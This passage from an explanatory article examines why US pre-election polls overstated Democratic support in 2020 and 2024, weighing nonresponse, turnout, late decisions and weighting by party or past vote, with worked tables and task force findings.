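Hidden support for Trump explains the 2020 errors poorly. If people had merely been embarrassed to say they supported him, polls should have been more accurate in races without him, but they overstated the Democrats' lead by 6.0 points in races for senator and governor, more than in the presidential race. This argument is weaker against the idea that voters hid their support for any Republican. Such voters should answer least reliably when a person asks the questions, and polls in which live interviewers called random numbers did have the largest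 average overstatement, at 6.0 points. But online polls, which have no interviewer, also overstated Biden's lead, and they reach different people, which could explain the difference between the two kinds of poll.

Late decisions explain little of the polling error in 2020. If they had caused it, polls should have become more accurate as the election approached. State polls improved only slightly, overstating Biden's lead by 4.3 points in the last two weeks and by 3.9 in the last three days, while national polls got slightly worse. Only 3.5% of respondents in state polls from the last three days named neither Biden nor Trump, so those polls would have overstated Biden's lead even if all of them had voted for Trump. Exit polls found that the 5% of voters nationally who decided in the final week leaned towards Trump, but they moved the lead by less than a point.

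To check turnout, Clinton and colleagues compared 13 state polls with official voting records. In Pennsylvania, 93% of Biden's supporters in the poll had voted, as had 92% of Trump's. Most of the other polls showed similarly small differences. In the three states they examined more closely, the largest discrepancy was among Biden supporters in Michigan who planned to vote on election day. Only 69% did, compared with 83% of Trump supporters with the same plan, but the group was so small that this shifted the lead by only about 1.5 points.

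These records are better evidence than asking people whether they voted, but they cover only a few pollsters. Jackson thought the task force had been too quick to dismiss the models pollsters use to decide who is likely to vote, since most companies keep those models secret. She cited a 2016 New York Times experiment in which pollsters adjusted the same raw data and got results ranging from a four-point Clinton lead to a one-point Trump lead.

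### Why the task force could not name a cause

With these explanations ruled out, nonresponse was the most likely source of error. To find out who was missing, Clinton and colleagues reweighted existing polls to match the official result, then looked at which groups grew or shrank. In one national telephone poll, Republicans had to rise from 30.7% to 33.7% of the sample and Democrats had to fall from 35.7% to 33.5%. College graduates stayed at 39.1%, which suggests the fault diagnosed in 2016 was no longer a problem in this poll.

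Having too few Republicans is only one possible explanation for the polls' error, as the table shows. It compares an invented poll of 2,000 people, in which Biden leads by 52% to 48%, with three possible electorates, scaled to the same size, in which the race is tied. Each cell shows votes for Biden, then for Trump.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The poll | 765–85 | 75–675 | 200–200 | 1,040–960 |
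| Electorate A: more Republicans, fewer Democrats | 720–80 | 80–720 | 200–200 | 1,000–1,000 |
| Electorate B: Republicans more loyal to Trump | 765–85 | 35–715 | 200–200 | 1,000–1,000 |
| Electorate C: independents favour Trump | 765–85 | 75–675 | 160–240 | 1,000–1,000 |

After the election, an investigator knows the poll's figures and the total vote, but not how many Republicans or independents voted or whom each group chose. All three electorates fit those facts. Reweighting the poll to match the result would give Republicans more weight in every case, because they were the respondents most likely to support Trump. But weighting by party would correct the poll only if electorate A were the real one.

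Some polls had already tried this remedy. In the last two weeks of the campaign, 46 state polls reported weighting by party and 22 by how people had voted in 2016, but their errors were about the same as those of 249 polls that used neither. This is evidence against the idea that the polls simply had too few Republicans, but it is not decisive, because those polls might have been less accurate without the extra weights.

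Respondents' past votes presented the same puzzle. In a Wisconsin poll, the weighted respondents had favoured Trump by three points in 2016, close to his real margin of one point. To reproduce the 2020 result, those who had voted in 2016 would have had to favour him by 12. Perhaps Trump's old supporters had turned out again in much greater numbers than Hillary Clinton's, or those who answered the poll were unusually likely to have switched to Biden. The error could also have come from people who hadn't voted in 2016.

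There were enough new voters in 2020 to affect the polls' overall accuracy. In a Michigan poll, 14% of respondents said they had not voted in 2016, while two sets of voter records put the true share at 27% and 34%. The new voters in the poll favoured Biden by 39 points. A rough estimate based on the change in each party's vote since 2016 puts his lead among them at 18 points, but it assumes that everyone who voted in both elections stuck with the same party. If polls overstated Biden's lead among new voters by 20 points, and new voters made up 30% of the electorate, that alone would overstate his overall lead by six points.

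The national telephone poll included slightly too many people from the most pro-Trump fifth of the country, but it got the vote in those counties badly wrong. Kennedy and colleagues had left open this possibility four years earlier, that a poll could reach enough people in the right places without those people being representative of their neighbours. Trump had told his supporters that polls were fake, so the most enthusiastic of them may have refused to take part. The task force considered this explanation reasonable but couldn't test it, because nobody knew how the people who refused had voted.

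Clinton and colleagues called their report "unsatisfyingly inconclusive". Jackson saw an advantage in that, because pollsters who had no single fault to point to could not go into the next election claiming to have fixed the problem.

### Better polls in 2024

The polls improved in 2024, when Trump beat Kamala Harris. In *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (October 2025), Pasek, Mercer and colleagues found that state presidential polls were the most accurate since 1944. They recalculated the errors for earlier elections by the same method, so their figures for 2016 and 2020 differ slightly from those above.

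| | National polls: average error | National polls: Democratic lead overstated by | State polls: average error | State polls: Democratic lead overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| 2020 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| 2024 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The average error and the average overstatement in the 2024 national polls were almost the same size, which happens only when nearly all polls miss in the same direction. The polls were more accurate than before, but they shared an error for the third presidential election in a row.

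Many pollsters had adjusted their samples for how people voted in 2020. Most people vote for the same party each time, so if a sample contains too few of Trump's past voters, giving them more weight should make the estimate more accurate. To see how much this helped, Pasek and colleagues reweighted raw data from dozens of polls. The raw samples overstated the Democratic lead by 8.6 points on average. Weighting by demographics reduced this to 5.5 points, and adding past votes reduced it to 3.4, although the last figure covers fewer polls because some had not recorded past votes.

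This is good evidence that weighting by past vote can correct part of the error, because the respondents stay the same and only the weights change. The benefit was less clear in the published polls, where some pollsters who ignored past votes were about as accurate as those who used them. People misremember or misreport how they voted, and pollsters also have to guess how the electorate has changed.

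A wrong guess about who will vote can skew a poll. Suppose that the Democrats won the last election by 52% to 48%, and that 90% of their voters return this time, compared with 95% of the Republicans'. If nobody switches sides and there are no new voters, the Democrats' lead falls to 1.3 points. A pollster who weights the sample to match the old result will still report a lead of four points. Something like this happened in 2024. Turnout rose in counties that had backed Trump in 2020 and fell in those that had backed Biden, while most pollsters assumed an electorate much like the previous one. The polls also included too few people who had not voted in 2020, a group that leaned Republican.

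Shared methods may also explain why the 2024 polls agreed so closely. Pasek and colleagues tested for herding by comparing each company's polls with other companies' polls from the week before and the week after. If a company copies its rivals, its polls should be closer to the earlier polls, which it could have seen, than to the later ones. Only one company's polls fit this pattern. But pollsters who independently make the same assumption about turnout will all make the same mistake if it is wrong, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

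### Did pollsters understand the problem by 2024?

The underlying problem seems to have persisted in 2024. The raw samples still leaned much too far towards the Democrats, and in Republican-leaning counties, pollsters still had more trouble reaching Republicans than Democrats. Weighting compensated for some of this but didn't explain why those Republicans didn't answer.

Past-vote weighting can't account for the whole improvement either, because pollsters had already tried it in 2020, and polls whose samples matched the 2016 vote still overstated Biden's lead. Something besides the method may have changed. Democrats and Republicans may have differed during the pandemic in how often they were at home to answer a call. The Trump voters who took part in 2024 polls may also have been more typical of Trump voters who did not. Pasek and colleagues could not say which of these mattered.

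Polls with similar overall results also disagreed about how particular groups were voting. Some had Harris winning Hispanic voters by 25 points and others had her behind. Small samples explain part of this range, but a poll can also get the total right because its errors in different groups cancel out.

Midterm polls do little to show whether the problem is solved. Polls in 2018 and 2022 had almost no overall lean towards either party, but large errors still followed in 2020. The three presidential elections in which polls overstated support for the Democrats all had Trump on the ballot, so an election without him would be more informative. Accurate polls in such an election could still mean either that pollsters had learned to correct their samples or that the samples no longer needed much correcting. Comparing the error in the raw data with the 8.6-point overstatement of 2024 would help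 show which.
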